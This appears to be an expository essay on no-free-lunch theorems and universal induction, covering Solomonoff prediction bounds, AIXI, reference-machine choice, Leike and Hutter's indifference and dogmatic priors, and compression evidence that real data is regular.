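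Critics can object to the assumption that a program generated the world. The program may calculate chances instead of definite outcomes, so the assumption allows for dice and radioactive decay, but it excludes worlds whose laws no computer could follow. Sterkenburg finds the assumption hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". A program's length also depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs it.

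Even if giving programs equal weight is the best way to represent ignorance, a person who does so still assumes structure, though only of a very general kind.

### Errors in prediction

A small example shows why the prior helps so much with prediction. Suppose a player knows that one of 1,000 sequences of 0s and 1s is correct, and she must guess each entry before seeing it. She always guesses the entry given by most of the sequences that have been right so far. Each wrong guess therefore rules out at least half of the remaining sequences. After nine mistakes only one sequence can be left, so she makes at most nine mistakes however long the game lasts.

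Solomonoff's predictor does the same with every program at once, and counts each program's vote by its weight. Let M be the total weight of the programs whose output matches the sequence so far. M starts at no more than 1, and each mistake cuts it at least in half. But the shortest program for the true sequence is never wrong, so M cannot fall below 2^−K, where K is that program's length. If the predictor has made E mistakes, then

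2^−K ≤ M ≤ 2^−E, and so E ≤ K.

The binary digits of π never settle into a repeating pattern, but if a 500-bit program can print them, the predictor makes at most 500 mistakes on the infinite sequence. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* describes the bound as tight "in a sense". We can also measure error by adding up the probabilities that the predictor gave to the wrong entries. For a sequence with a description of k bits, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) limits this total to k ln 2 plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of k. For 100 bits, the main term is about 69.

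If the world involves chance, even someone who knows the true probabilities will make mistakes. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, compares the universal predictor with such a person. If she expects L mistakes, the universal predictor expects at most

2K ln 2 + 2√(L · K ln 2)

more, where K is now the complexity of the probabilities. With K = 100 and L = 1,000,000, that is about 16,800 extra mistakes, or 1.7%.

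These bounds limit how many mistakes the predictor makes, but not when it makes them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* therefore overstates the result when it describes the predictor as able to predict any computable sequence with high probability after a relatively short initial segment. For example, a short program can print a million 0s followed by 1s forever. By the time the 1s begin, the predictor will have been almost certain of another 0 for some time, so it will get the first 1 wrong. The bound still holds, because the predictor has made few mistakes by then and soon recovers.

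The predictor can also find a pattern that covers only part of a sequence. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane considered sequences in which every entry appears twice, such as 00 11 00 00 11. Even if the first entry of each pair follows no rule, the predictor's error on the second shrinks to zero. The total error on the predictable entries may still be large, however. For patterns in general, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* gives no bound on the plain sum of these errors. It bounds the sum only after raising each error to a power greater than 1, which makes small errors count for less, and even this bound grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program.

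All of these results rely on the predictor seeing the right answer after every guess, whatever it guessed. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* shows what can go wrong when the learner sees only some of the answers. Take the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and let the correct label of each be its first digit. A learner who sees the labels of the first eight strings sees only 0s. The simplest rule that fits them is probably "always 0", which gets all of the other eight wrong. If a coin toss had decided which labels the learner saw, the simplest rule that fitted them would very likely have been the correct one. (With so few strings, the choice of computer can affect which rule is simplest, but the same thing happens with thousands.)

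Lattimore and Hutter prove that some classification rule beats guessing under the universal prior if there are enough cases and the learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of them. This rule answers "1" when every label so far has been 1. They call the result "extremely weak" and doubt that even the best rule would do well without good examples. An agent always faces the problem of getting good examples, because its actions determine which outcomes it sees.

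### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that chooses its acts using the universal prior. Each possible world is now a program q that takes in the agent's acts and returns observations and payoffs. At every step, AIXI discards the programs that don't fit its history and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−ℓ(q). It then finds the policy π with the largest value of

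Σ 2^−ℓ(q) · U(π, q),

where U(π, q) is the total payoff that π would collect in q from now until some chosen horizon, and takes that policy's next act. AIXI is a consequentialist decision procedure in its purest form, but no computer can run it, for the same reason that no computer can calculate the universal prior. Hutter describes a computable version that does at least as well as any agent with a program of up to l bits and a computing time of up to t per step. Its own computing time grows in proportion to t · 2^l.

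Legg and Hutter use the same weights to define an agent's intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(w) · U(π, w)

The sum runs over all computable worlds in which the total payoff cannot exceed 1, and U(π, w) is π's expected payoff in w. Apart from a constant factor, the sum is the expected payoff of π under a universal prior. Hibbard was examining this measure when he asked what would happen if the weights did not favor any world. AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined as the agent that maximizes this sum.

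Legg and Hutter argue that random action scores lower than any agent that isn't trying to fail, because random action doesn't exploit even the simplest regularities. They compare it with an agent that records the average payoff that has followed each act, takes the act with the highest average 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. They expect this agent to do better than random action in almost all worlds, but they don't prove it.

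One of Legg and Hutter's examples is an exception. The agent has two buttons and earns a payoff only when it presses a different button from the last one. Once a button has produced a payoff, the agent presses that button about 95% of the time, so it switches on fewer than one press in ten. Random action switches on half of its presses and earns more, so a sensible-looking rule can do worse than random action even in a very simple world. An agent that remembers its last two acts can learn to alternate, and they use the example to show why a longer memory raises an agent's score.

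Acting well also requires foresight. Suppose a shopper buys coffee every day from one of two shops. Each has a fixed price of $1, $2, $3 or $4, and all sixteen combinations are equally likely. (The numbers come from an example of Hutter's.) The first shop charges her $2, and she expects to pay $2.50 at the second. If she thinks only about the next cup, she will never try the second shop. But the second shop has a one in four chance of charging $1, which would save her $1 on every later day, so trying it saves money on average if she has at least four days left. AIXI can account for these later savings because it compares whole policies. A predictor does not need this foresight because it receives the next entry whatever it guesses.

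Even an agent that plans ahead learns mainly about the acts it takes. Hutter proves that AIXI's predictions converge on the truth along the path it follows, but points out that for its acts to become the best ones, its beliefs about the acts it passes over must become accurate too. A diner who always goes to the same restaurant may learn to predict every meal there and never find out that the restaurant across the street is better.

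Some mistakes are also permanent. In one of Hutter's pairs of worlds, the agent first chooses between two doors. One leads to heaven, where every later payoff is 1, and the other to hell, where every later payoff is 0. The left door leads to heaven in one world, and the right door does in the other. An agent that knew which world it was in would choose heaven, but any deterministic policy ends up in hell in one of the two. In prediction, the extra loss from not knowing the world is at most a small multiple of the world's complexity, but here it can be the agent's entire future payoff, even though both worlds have very short programs.

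An agent with the prior does better where it can recover from early mistakes. Hutter reports that if a single policy eventually earns close to the best possible average payoff in every world of a class, an agent like AIXI whose prior covers that class will too. One such class is the set of gambling machines whose levers each have their own fixed chance of paying.

### Search rules under the universal prior

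Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter studied how much a simplicity prior helps with search, the original subject of the no-free-lunch theorems. In their setting, an agent tries one new act after another, and each act has a fixed payoff. Each program is given the list of acts and possible payoffs, so a world's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that assigns every act its payoff.

Their Theorem 15 shows that, with enough acts, some rules outperform others on at least one measure. The proof compares two worlds in which one act has value 1 and all others have value 0. In the first world, the best act is the first on the list, which a program can state in a fixed number of bits, say 20, however long the list is. In the second world, the best act is one that is hard to describe. Such an act exists because a prefix code for n acts has at most n/2 programs of length log₂n − 1 or less,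 so at least half of the acts need longer programs. Once the list has more than about two million acts, these programs are longer than 20 bits.

The two worlds then have different weights, although one is a shuffled version of the other, so the prior is not block uniform. All rules tie if and only if the prior is block uniform.

Theorem 16 concerns the number of tries needed to find an act with the highest possible payoff, because a difference on some measures may be of no use to anyone. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter construct two rules that differ in only one situation. Both start by trying every act except the first on the list and a few that are hard to describe. If all of these pay 0, one rule tries the first act next and then one of the hard-to-describe acts, while the other tries them in the opposite order. With enough acts, the first act is more likely to have the highest payoff, because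 the world where only the first act pays keeps a fixed share of the weight, while the share for worlds where a hard-to-describe act pays most shrinks. The first rule therefore does better on average, but it saves only one try, and only in the rare case that the search gets that far.

### Needles in haystacks

The proof establishes only a tiny advantage, and there is a limit on how large any advantage can be. In a needle-in-a-haystack world with 1,000 acts, one act, the needle, has a payoff of 1 and the rest have a payoff of 0. This world is very simple, since a program needs only a fixed number of bits to specify that there is one needle and about 10 more to specify its position. A typical table of 1,000 payoffs takes about 1,000 bits.

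If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every rule has the same chance of finding it on the first try, the second and so on. The average number of tries is

(1 + 2 + … + 1,000)/1,000 = 500.5.

Random search without repeats takes 500.5 tries on average, and so does AIXI or any other procedure. Every failed try returns a 0, which rules out one position and gives no information about the others.

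The player who had to pick out one sequence from 1,000 also needed about 10 bits of information, but she made at most nine mistakes because each one eliminated at least half of the remaining possibilities. Each failed search for the needle eliminates only one. A needle world is easy to predict, since a person who always expects a payoff of 0 will be wrong only once, but she may still have no idea which act to choose.

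Hutter found the same gap when he tried to bound the number of errors AIXI makes. In a class of worlds where one complicated act is always correct and all others are wrong, any agent may make about 2^K errors, where K is the world's complexity. For K = 10, that is about 1,000 errors, compared with 10 for prediction. He concluded that no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend on the world's complexity alone.

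Needle worlds keep their share of the universal prior as the number of acts grows. With n acts, describing the needle's position takes about log₂n bits, so each needle world has a weight of at least c/n for some constant c. There are n of them, so together they have a weight of at least c. Theorem 22 follows at once: under the universal prior, the expected number of tries needed to find the best act is at least

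c · (n + 1)/2

for every rule, including rules that no computer could follow. If c were 1%, this would be about five tries with 1,000 acts and five million with a billion.

Theorem 18 gives a similar limit for computable rules on a much wider range of measures. Its proof resembles Putnam's argument against a universal forecaster. A short program can contain a copy of a search rule, run the rule on every possible table, and output the table on which the rule does worst. The program's length doesn't depend on the number of acts, so this table always has at least a fixed weight. On this table, the rule finds the best act only on its last try, so its expected number of tries is at least a fixed fraction of the number of acts.

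That fraction may be tiny. For a rule with a 100-bit description it is about 2^−100, so with a billion acts the theorem requires far less than a single try. The limit would matter only with more than about 10^30 acts. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter see "little need to be too gloomy" about the result. They also note that rules can differ greatly in the fraction of acts they need to try. One rule might need half on average and another only a hundredth, and both would satisfy the theorems.

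The theorems are also about the average number of tries, which a few very long searches can dominate. Suppose needle worlds have 1% of the weight, and in all other worlds a rule finds the best of a billion acts within ten tries. The average is then about five million tries, even though 99% of searches end within ten. If the best act always has a payoff of 1, failing to find the needles lowers the rule's expected payoff by only 0.01. So under a universal prior, a rule could have a much higher expected payoff than random action even if its average search is very long. The theorems neither prove this nor rule it out.

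### The 2026 case for universal induction

The arguments so far assume that the world is probably simple, or at least that a program produced it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend the universal prior without either assumption. They accept that experience cannot supply a learner's first bias, and extend this point to evolution with a toy model. Each creature in an infinite population carries a rule that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. Each day, all the creatures face the same number, and only those whose rule returns it unchanged survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three numbers correctly. But if every possible rule was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will pass a test on a new number, the same fraction as without selection.

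Real evolution could do better because it did not start from a uniform distribution. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules form simple circuits more often than complicated ones, so creatures with simple rules were more common from the beginning.

However, they base their case on accessibility rather than simplicity, because any prior favors things with short descriptions in some language. Something is accessible if a short program can produce or fetch it using the information a person already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can get it with one short command. Next year's sports results are inaccessible to everyone. Their version of Solomonoff's predictor can look up all the information available to its user, and it weights methods by the length of the programs that reach them using that information.

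Ebtekar and colleagues measure performance by logarithmic loss. A forecaster loses one bit if she gave a probability of 1/2 to what happened, two bits if she gave it 1/4, and so on. Suppose the universal predictor gives some rival method a weight of 1/1,024. It then gives any series of events at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the rival gives it, so its total loss is at most 10 bits more than the rival's. Theorem 3 gives a sharper bound: up to a constant, the predictor's extra loss is at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the predictor could not look up. A rival could therefore do 1,000 bits better only if its code contained roughly 1,000 bits of such information. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create this information.

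The theorem holds for any data, even data chosen by an adversary. It therefore gives a person with no view about the world some reason to prefer universal induction to the other methods she could use, but no reason to expect accurate predictions. If a fair coin decides every outcome, she will do no better than someone who always assigns probability 1/2. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their predictor will be accurate.

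An agent who uses the universal predictor risks a slightly larger loss for the chance of a much smaller one. Always saying 1/2 loses exactly one bit per outcome, or 10,000 bits after 10,000 outcomes. The universal predictor loses at most a constant amount more than this on any sequence, and if a 200-bit program generates the outcomes, it loses at most about 200 bits in total. The agent still needs a prior to say whether the risk is worth taking on average. Under the uniform prior it isn't, because always saying 1/2 then has the lowest expected loss.

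No computer can run the universal predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues treat universal induction as an ideal and cite preliminary evidence that large neural networks roughly approximate it.

The theorem also covers only prediction, where every method receives the same data, whereas agents that choose differently receive different data. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell worlds, an agent that goes through the wrong door can soon predict every later payoff with almost no further error, because they are all 0.

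## How a simplicity prior can fail to guide action

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so the universal prior depends on the choice of reference machine. Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. On an ordinary machine, almost certainly no short program prints a record of a million coin tosses, so the universal prior gives that record a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine can be built to print the record when it receives the one-bit program "0". If a program starts with "1", the second machine skips that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. It can do everything the ordinary machine can, so it is also universal, but its prior gives the record a probability of more than one half.

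### What a change of machine costs a predictor

Any universal machine can run another's programs if a translating program comes first. If the translator is 100 bits long, switching machines lengthens the shortest program for any sequence by at most 100 bits. The limit on a universal predictor's mistakes rises by the same amount. If the limit for the digits of π was 500 mistakes, it is now 600, however many digits are predicted. Every hypothesis also keeps at least 2^−100 of its previous weight. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) identifies this property as the key to proving that the predictor's forecasts converge.

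*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how theorists usually treat the choice of machine as largely unimportant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. For example, whichever universal machine is used, the predictor becomes almost certain of another 1 after a long enough run of 1s.

But "long enough" can differ greatly between machines. Sterkenburg points out that changing the machine can alter the probability of a given sequence by any factor. Suppose that on some machine "the lever pays nine times and then stops" takes 2 bits and "the lever always pays" takes 12. After nine payoffs, a player who considers only these two possibilities is 99.9% confident that the tenth pull will fail. If it pays, she drops that hypothesis at once. A predictor with a bad machine always gets such a correction, because it sees the next outcome whatever it guessed.

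Even a predictor has less protection if it must commit to a guess. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only logarithmic loss, which lets an uncertain forecaster hedge. If we count mistakes instead, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which every entry is the opposite of the universal predictor's guess, so the predictor is always wrong. On the same sequence, either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time, and tossing a coin would be right half the time on average. No computer can generate this sequence, so the example does not contradict the limit on mistakes for computable sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that it could arise naturally.

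### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of machine can do much more harm to an agent. One of their constructions removes the advantage of consequentialist procedures altogether.

Suppose an agent chooses left or right m times. Leike and Hutter modify an ordinary reference machine so that every program must begin with a key of m bits, one for each choice. If the bit is 0, the world receives the agent's choice unchanged, and if it is 1, the world receives the opposite. The rest of the program runs as it would on the ordinary machine.

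With m = 1, the agent pulls one of two levers once. Every program p on the old machine becomes two programs on the new one, 0p and 1p. Both are one bit longer than p, so they have equal weight. 0p describes the same world as p, and 1p describes that world with the levers swapped. The table shows the effect on a prior that originally favored the left lever, with the weights scaled to add up to 1.

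| World | Weight on the old machine | Weight on the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| Only the left lever pays | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Only the right lever pays | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both pay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither pays | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Expected payoff of pulling left** | **0.7** | **0.5** |
| **Expected payoff of pulling right** | **0.3** | **0.5** |

Half of the 0.6 weight has moved to the mirror-image world, and half of the 0.2 has moved the other way. Any starting weights would give the same result, so the two levers always tie.

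For a longer lifetime of m steps, there are 2^m keys, all with equal weight. Scrambling any sequence of acts with each key in turn produces every possible sequence exactly once. The outcome probabilities, averaged over the keys, are therefore the same whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same expected payoff. If the agent has more than two acts to choose from, we can arrange them in a circle and let each part of the key set how many places to move round it.

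Dora stays with a lever after a win and switches after a loss. In a world where one lever always pays and the other never does, she would normally learn which is which from her first pull. Under the indifference prior, she learns only how the key and the world combined on the first round. A separate bit governs the second round, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so she is as likely to win by staying as by switching. If a single bit governed all the rounds, the levers would be just as hard to tell apart at the start, but Dora could learn which was better.

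The agent can still learn to predict. Some programs describe worlds that give a payoff on every round whatever the agent does, and scrambling has no effect on them. After a long run of payoffs, the agent may reasonably expect another. The indifference prior therefore contains structure, but none that could help the agent choose, much as when every act has the same unknown payoff.

It is also a universal prior, because a key of all zeros leaves the acts unchanged, so every computable world keeps at least 2^−m of its old weight. Hibbard remarked in 2008 that it would be interesting to construct a machine on which all agents score almost equally. Leike and Hutter's machine does this even for agents that live forever, provided they care less about the distant future. If the first m payoffs account for 99% of what an agent cares about, no policy can beat random action by more than 0.01 on a scale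 from 0 to 1.

Leike and Hutter call their machine unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, so an agent that will act 1,000 times must use a machine on which even the simplest world takes more than 1,000 bits to describe. The limit on a predictor's mistakes is then also above 1,000, so it doesn't rule out a mistake on every one of 1,000 predictions. The machine also depends on m, so if the agent lives longer than expected, its later acts are not scrambled and the proof no longer applies. These objections are strong for long lifetimes but weak for very short ones, because the key for a single act is one bit long and a machine with no one-bit programs is not strange.

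### The dogmatic prior

Under the indifference prior, the agent has no reason to prefer one policy over another. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior instead gives it a strong reason to keep following a particular policy, and we can construct such a prior for almost any policy.

Suppose the policy is "always pull left" and payoffs range from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter add a special world to an ordinary universal prior. While the agent pulls left, the special world behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. If the agent ever pulls right, every payoff from then on is 0. The special world gets a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary prior, scaled down, gets a total of 1/200. (The weights need not add up to 1, since only their ratio affects the agent's choices.)

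The agent therefore starts out about 99% confident that pulling right would ruin it. As long as it pulls left, the special world and the ordinary prior make the same predictions, so no outcome can change this confidence. Even if the ordinary prior predicted a payoff of 1 on every round after a switch, the agent would expect an average of less than 0.01 from pulling right. It will keep pulling left as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

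Suppose the left lever actually pays on 2% of pulls and the right lever pays every time. The agent never tries the right lever as long as its estimate for the left one stays near 0.02. A player who pulled at random would average 0.51 per pull, about 25 times the agent's average. The agent may forecast its own payoffs very accurately, so nothing it sees gives it reason to doubt its prior.

Leike and Hutter also apply the dogmatic prior to an agent that earns a point for each correct guess about a sequence of 0s and 1s. If the policy it keeps following is right only on every third entry, it averages 1/3 of a point per guess, while random guessing averages 1/2. An agent that cared only about the next point would do well, because the prospect of later punishment would not deter it from leaving the policy. The dogmatic agent does badly because it looks ahead, even though looking ahead gave the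 coffee drinker a reason to try the second shop.

Hutter's result about gambling machines doesn't apply to the dogmatic prior, because it requires a single policy that eventually does well in every world in the class. The dogmatic prior covers all computable worlds, including ones with permanent punishments, and no policy does well in all of them. Leike and Hutter note an exception. If the class contains only worlds where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and the agent looks further and further ahead as time goes on, it eventually performs as well as if it had known the world from the start.

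They prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. So if we know that such an agent maximizes expected payoff under a universal prior, but not which universal machine defines the prior, we can infer nothing about how it will behave.

### Scores that depend on the machine

The same freedom to choose the machine affects Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is an agent's expected payoff under a universal prior. They cautioned that this choice can change how agents rank. Hibbard proved that some restriction on the machine is necessary, because without one a single world can determine almost the entire score.

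Hibbard's Proposition 1 applies to any computable world. He builds a machine on which the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen world. A program that starts with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1 never halts. If a program starts with eleven 0s, the machine skips them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. The chosen world has a weight of 1/2, and all the other worlds together have a weight of less than 0.001. An agent's score is therefore half its payoff in the chosen world, plus less than 0.001 from all the other worlds. By using more 0s, Hibbard can make the second part as small as he likes.

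Leike and Hutter use a similar method to give AIXI a very low score. They find AIXI's first act and put 99.9% of the test's weight on a world where that act leads to payoffs of 0 forever and any other first act leads to payoffs of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that chooses at random between two acts scores at least 0.4995. AIXI would get the highest possible score if it used the same machine as the test, but here the machines differ. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

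In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to turn the measure into a practical test. They accept that there is no standard universal machine and that the choice can strongly affect the results of limited agents. They expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to do well on any machine if they can train on sample worlds before the test. This is plausible, but an agent would learn from the samples which kinds of world the test favors, so the training would add to or correct its prior's assumptions about structure.

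A more natural machine would not spread the score evenly over worlds either. As Hibbard notes, on any machine a finite number of worlds determines all but a tiny part of an agent's score, because the weights add up to at most 1.

### Exploration and optimism

Leike and Hutter trace the dogmatic agent's failure to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and relies heavily on its prior. It may then never gather the evidence that would correct the prior.

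One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends, as Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp to do. At each moment, the agent's expected payoff in the actual world may fall short of the best expected payoff still achievable from that point. In every computable world, the average of this shortfall over time shrinks to zero, whatever the reference machine.

To achieve this guarantee, BayesExp must sometimes take acts that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with what it could still achieve. An agent could therefore meet the standard by entering a world's hell, where every policy earns 0 and so the gap is zero.

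Another remedy is optimism, which means acting as if the actual world were the most favorable one that fits the agent's history. In the dogmatic example, an optimistic agent would soon try the right lever, because in some possible worlds that lever always gives a reward. It would ignore the large weight on the special world, where trying the right lever ends all later reward. One trial is enough to find out if the right lever is better, but the agent loses all later reward if the special world is the actual one.

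The agent cannot learn which of these situations it is in by pulling the left lever, however many times it does so, so a rule that always explores is a bet that permanent punishments are rare. That is often a good bet when choosing between restaurants and a bad one when choosing between unfamiliar mushrooms. Exploration also would not help an agent with the indifference prior, because nothing it could observe during its m acts would make one remaining act look better than another.

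### The search for a natural machine

Many people would rather exclude the bad machines from the start. One proposal is to allow a machine only if it and some ordinary reference machine can each run the other's programs with a short translator. Leike and Hutter object that we would then face the same problem in choosing the ordinary machine.

The requirement may also be too weak. According to their own estimates, the dogmatic machine in the example above needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favored policy, but "always pull left" is short. For the one-act indifference prior, one extra bit is enough to run the old programs.

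Müller tried to identify natural machines without choosing one first, on the idea that an unnatural machine should be hard for others to imitate. An ordinary machine needs a million bits of input to imitate the machine that prints a million coin tosses on command, while that machine needs only one bit to imitate an ordinary one. Müller imagined feeding random bits to a machine until it began to act like another machine, then continuing from there. If this random walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, those shares could serve as the machines' weights.

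He proved that no such stable shares exist when the walk covers all universal machines. There is an infinite series of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1, so the walk can continue along the series forever without returning. Stable shares do exist for some smaller sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

Müller thinks every other attempt must fail too, because we can always rename the things that strings of bits describe. A physicist could record the state of a box of gas by listing the particles' positions and then their velocities, or the other way round. The two records may have different complexities, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. This is similar to Goodman's "grue" problem, in which two vocabularies describe the same emeralds but make different predictions seem simple.

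*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* is more hopeful, arguing that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding programs, and that an encoding is easier to defend as natural than a machine is. It accepts that this doesn't solve the problem.

Averaging over machines doesn't solve the problem either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studied a predictor that spreads its weight over all universal machines and shifts it towards those that predict the data well. He proved that this averaging produces exactly the same set of priors as single machines do. With suitable weights, the average can equal any machine's prior, so someone still has to choose the weights.

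Others draw on the physical world. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe itself as the reference machine, and measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. Hibbard suggests describing worlds in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, and setting upper and lower limits on the length of their programs. He acknowledges that the arithmetic gives more weight to worlds like ours, in which similar acts tend to have similar results. These proposals might well produce good priors, but they do so by building in facts about the world that an agent with no assumptions would not have.

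Ebtekar and colleagues think the choice of machine need not matter much. People could agree on a simple common machine and let each user look up any other language she knows. She would then need only a short pointer to use a better machine that she already has access to. This is a good answer for prediction, but they make no similar claim for agents. A short pointer does not protect against a dogmatic prior that is only 7 bits away.

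In his 2026 survey, Sterkenburg judges that the theory of universal induction gives no guidance on which universal machine to use. The theory's main achievement is a predictor that eventually succeeds on every computable pattern, and a predictor based on any universal machine has this property. Preferring one machine therefore requires a further argument, and he says such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

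Computable approximations make the problem worse. Sterkenburg notes that any prediction method a computer can run counts as an approximation of universal induction, given a suitable choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. He also reports the philosopher Sven Neth's argument that defenders of universal induction cannot rely on two of their replies at once. They often dismiss the worry about the choice of machine because predictors based on different machines will almost certainly agree in the long run. They also recommend approximations, since no computer can run the ideal predictor, but two approximations need not come to agree.

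The advice to favor simple worlds is therefore incomplete without a definition of simplicity. Suppose three players have each won nine times on the left lever. The first measures simplicity with an ordinary machine, the second with the indifference machine, and the third with a dogmatic machine that favors the policy of pulling left nine times and then always pulling right. The first has a reason to pull left again, the second has no reason to prefer either lever, and the third is almost certain that a tenth pull on the left would make her lose every later payoff. Her nine wins don't weaken this belief, because they fit the favored policy. Yet all three give more weight to worlds with shorter programs on their own machines. Most people would side with the first player, because they doubt that anything scrambles each pull afresh or punishes a wrong pull forever. Those doubts are assumptions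 about how the outcomes of different acts are related.

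## Evidence that the actual world is regular, and the charge of circularity

Many people accept that no procedure beats random action on average over all possible worlds, but reply that we live in only one world and that it is regular. In Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, for example, Yudkowsky grants that no strategy does better in every universe, but argues that one can still do better in the actual universe, which is far more orderly than a universe of randomly arranged atoms.

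Yudkowsky accepts some theorems of this kind, including the second law of thermodynamics, which does rule out perpetual motion in the actual universe. But he argues that no such theorem can prove machine intelligence impossible, since the same reasoning would show that human brains can't work. This is a good answer to anyone who draws that conclusion, but it doesn't affect the argument about consequentialist procedures, which allows that brains work and concludes only that they rely on structure in the world.

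In the forum post *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Byrnes similarly replies that planning in the real world or inventing a technology is very different from guessing the values of a function set by rolling dice.

### Why a uniform prior is a poor model of nature

Häggström's *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005) develops the reply in more detail, in response to an argument about evolution by William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design. Dembski treated evolution as a search through DNA sequences. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 sequences up to the length of the human genome, and a random search would almost certainly never find one that produces a large animal. Dembski inferred from the no-free-lunch theorems that natural selection could do no better than a random search unless a designer had matched the search to the fitness function, which gives the fitness of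 each sequence.

Häggström points out that a uniform prior over fitness functions amounts to drawing the fitness of each sequence independently. Changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would then be as bad as writing a new genome at random, which would almost certainly produce no creature at all. He writes that, given how often human DNA mutates, "we would all be dead". In fact, most single-letter changes have no detectable effect on fitness. Mutation mostly produces sequences close to ones that already work, so natural selection benefits from neighboring sequences having similar fitness. Häggström adds that this similarity doesn't guarantee that evolution will reach the fittest sequences.

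Dembski also claimed that if the fitness function was not a typical draw from the uniform distribution, a designer must have set it up. Häggström replies that there was never any reason to expect natural processes to produce a uniform distribution, which is rarely a good model of a physical or biological system. Similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature, and science can often explain why. Many mutations have no effect, for example, because most human DNA doesn't code for anything.

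Häggström gives a thought experiment to show how strongly the uniform prior favors disorder. Suppose biologists test 1,000 pairs of neighboring sequences, with each pair far from the others. Paired sequences nearly always have almost the same fitness, while different pairs usually differ widely. Most scientists would infer that neighbors generally have similar fitness. Scientists with a uniform prior would instead expect the next two neighbors to differ as much as any two sequences picked at random. He reasonably counts this against the prior. But the thousand pairs are evidence about the next pair only for someone whose prior allows for such a pattern.

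Rejecting the uniform prior is also not enough to show that a particular procedure works. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, emphasizes that, loosely speaking, for any two rules, as many priors favor the first as favor the second. The machine whose payoffs reverse after every round is perfectly orderly, yet Dora does worse on it than a player who pulls at random. The reply therefore needs evidence about which kind of order the world has.

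### Measuring the regularity of real data

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) tests whether real data is regular. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program that produces a dataset, but the combined length of a compressed copy and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues used bzip2, a standard compression program, to compress collections of Amazon reviews and recorded speech before and after shuffling the data.

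| Dataset | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (audio) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

Almost no uniformly random file is compressible. Goldblum and colleagues put the chance that such a file would compress to as small a size as the reviews did at less than 10^−1,292,913,987. Comparison with shuffled copies is a better test of structure, because a wasteful file format can make even disordered data compressible. Shuffling more than doubled the compressed size of the reviews, so much of the saving came from the order of the text. It increased the compressed size of the audio by 16%.

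It matters more to a learner whether the cases she has seen help her predict others. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether neural networks could compress the labels in a dataset. A network gives each possible label a probability, and the higher the probability it gives the correct label, the fewer bits it takes to record that label. With ten equally common labels, each takes 3.32 bits without a network, but only 1 bit if the network gives the correct label a probability of 1/2. For 60,000 images, this would save about 139,000 bits, minus the size of the compressed network. Goldblum and colleagues found large savings on most of the data tables they tried and on two standard collections of labeled photographs.

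They also proved that this almost never works with random labels. Apart from small terms, a network can't save more bits than its own description takes up. A network with a million-bit description could therefore save at most about a thousandth of a bit per label on a billion random labels.

Next, they tested whether a network built for one kind of data could learn from another. Convolutional networks look for local patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture. Goldblum and colleagues gave them tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, turning each column into a pixel. Neighboring pixels had no special relation to each other, yet the networks predicted well. A mathematical bound accounts for most of this success:

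error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here K is the compressed network's length in bits, n is the number of examples, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. If the network compresses to 10,000 bits and there are a million examples, then with 95% confidence its error rate on new cases is at most about 6 percentage points higher than on the examples.
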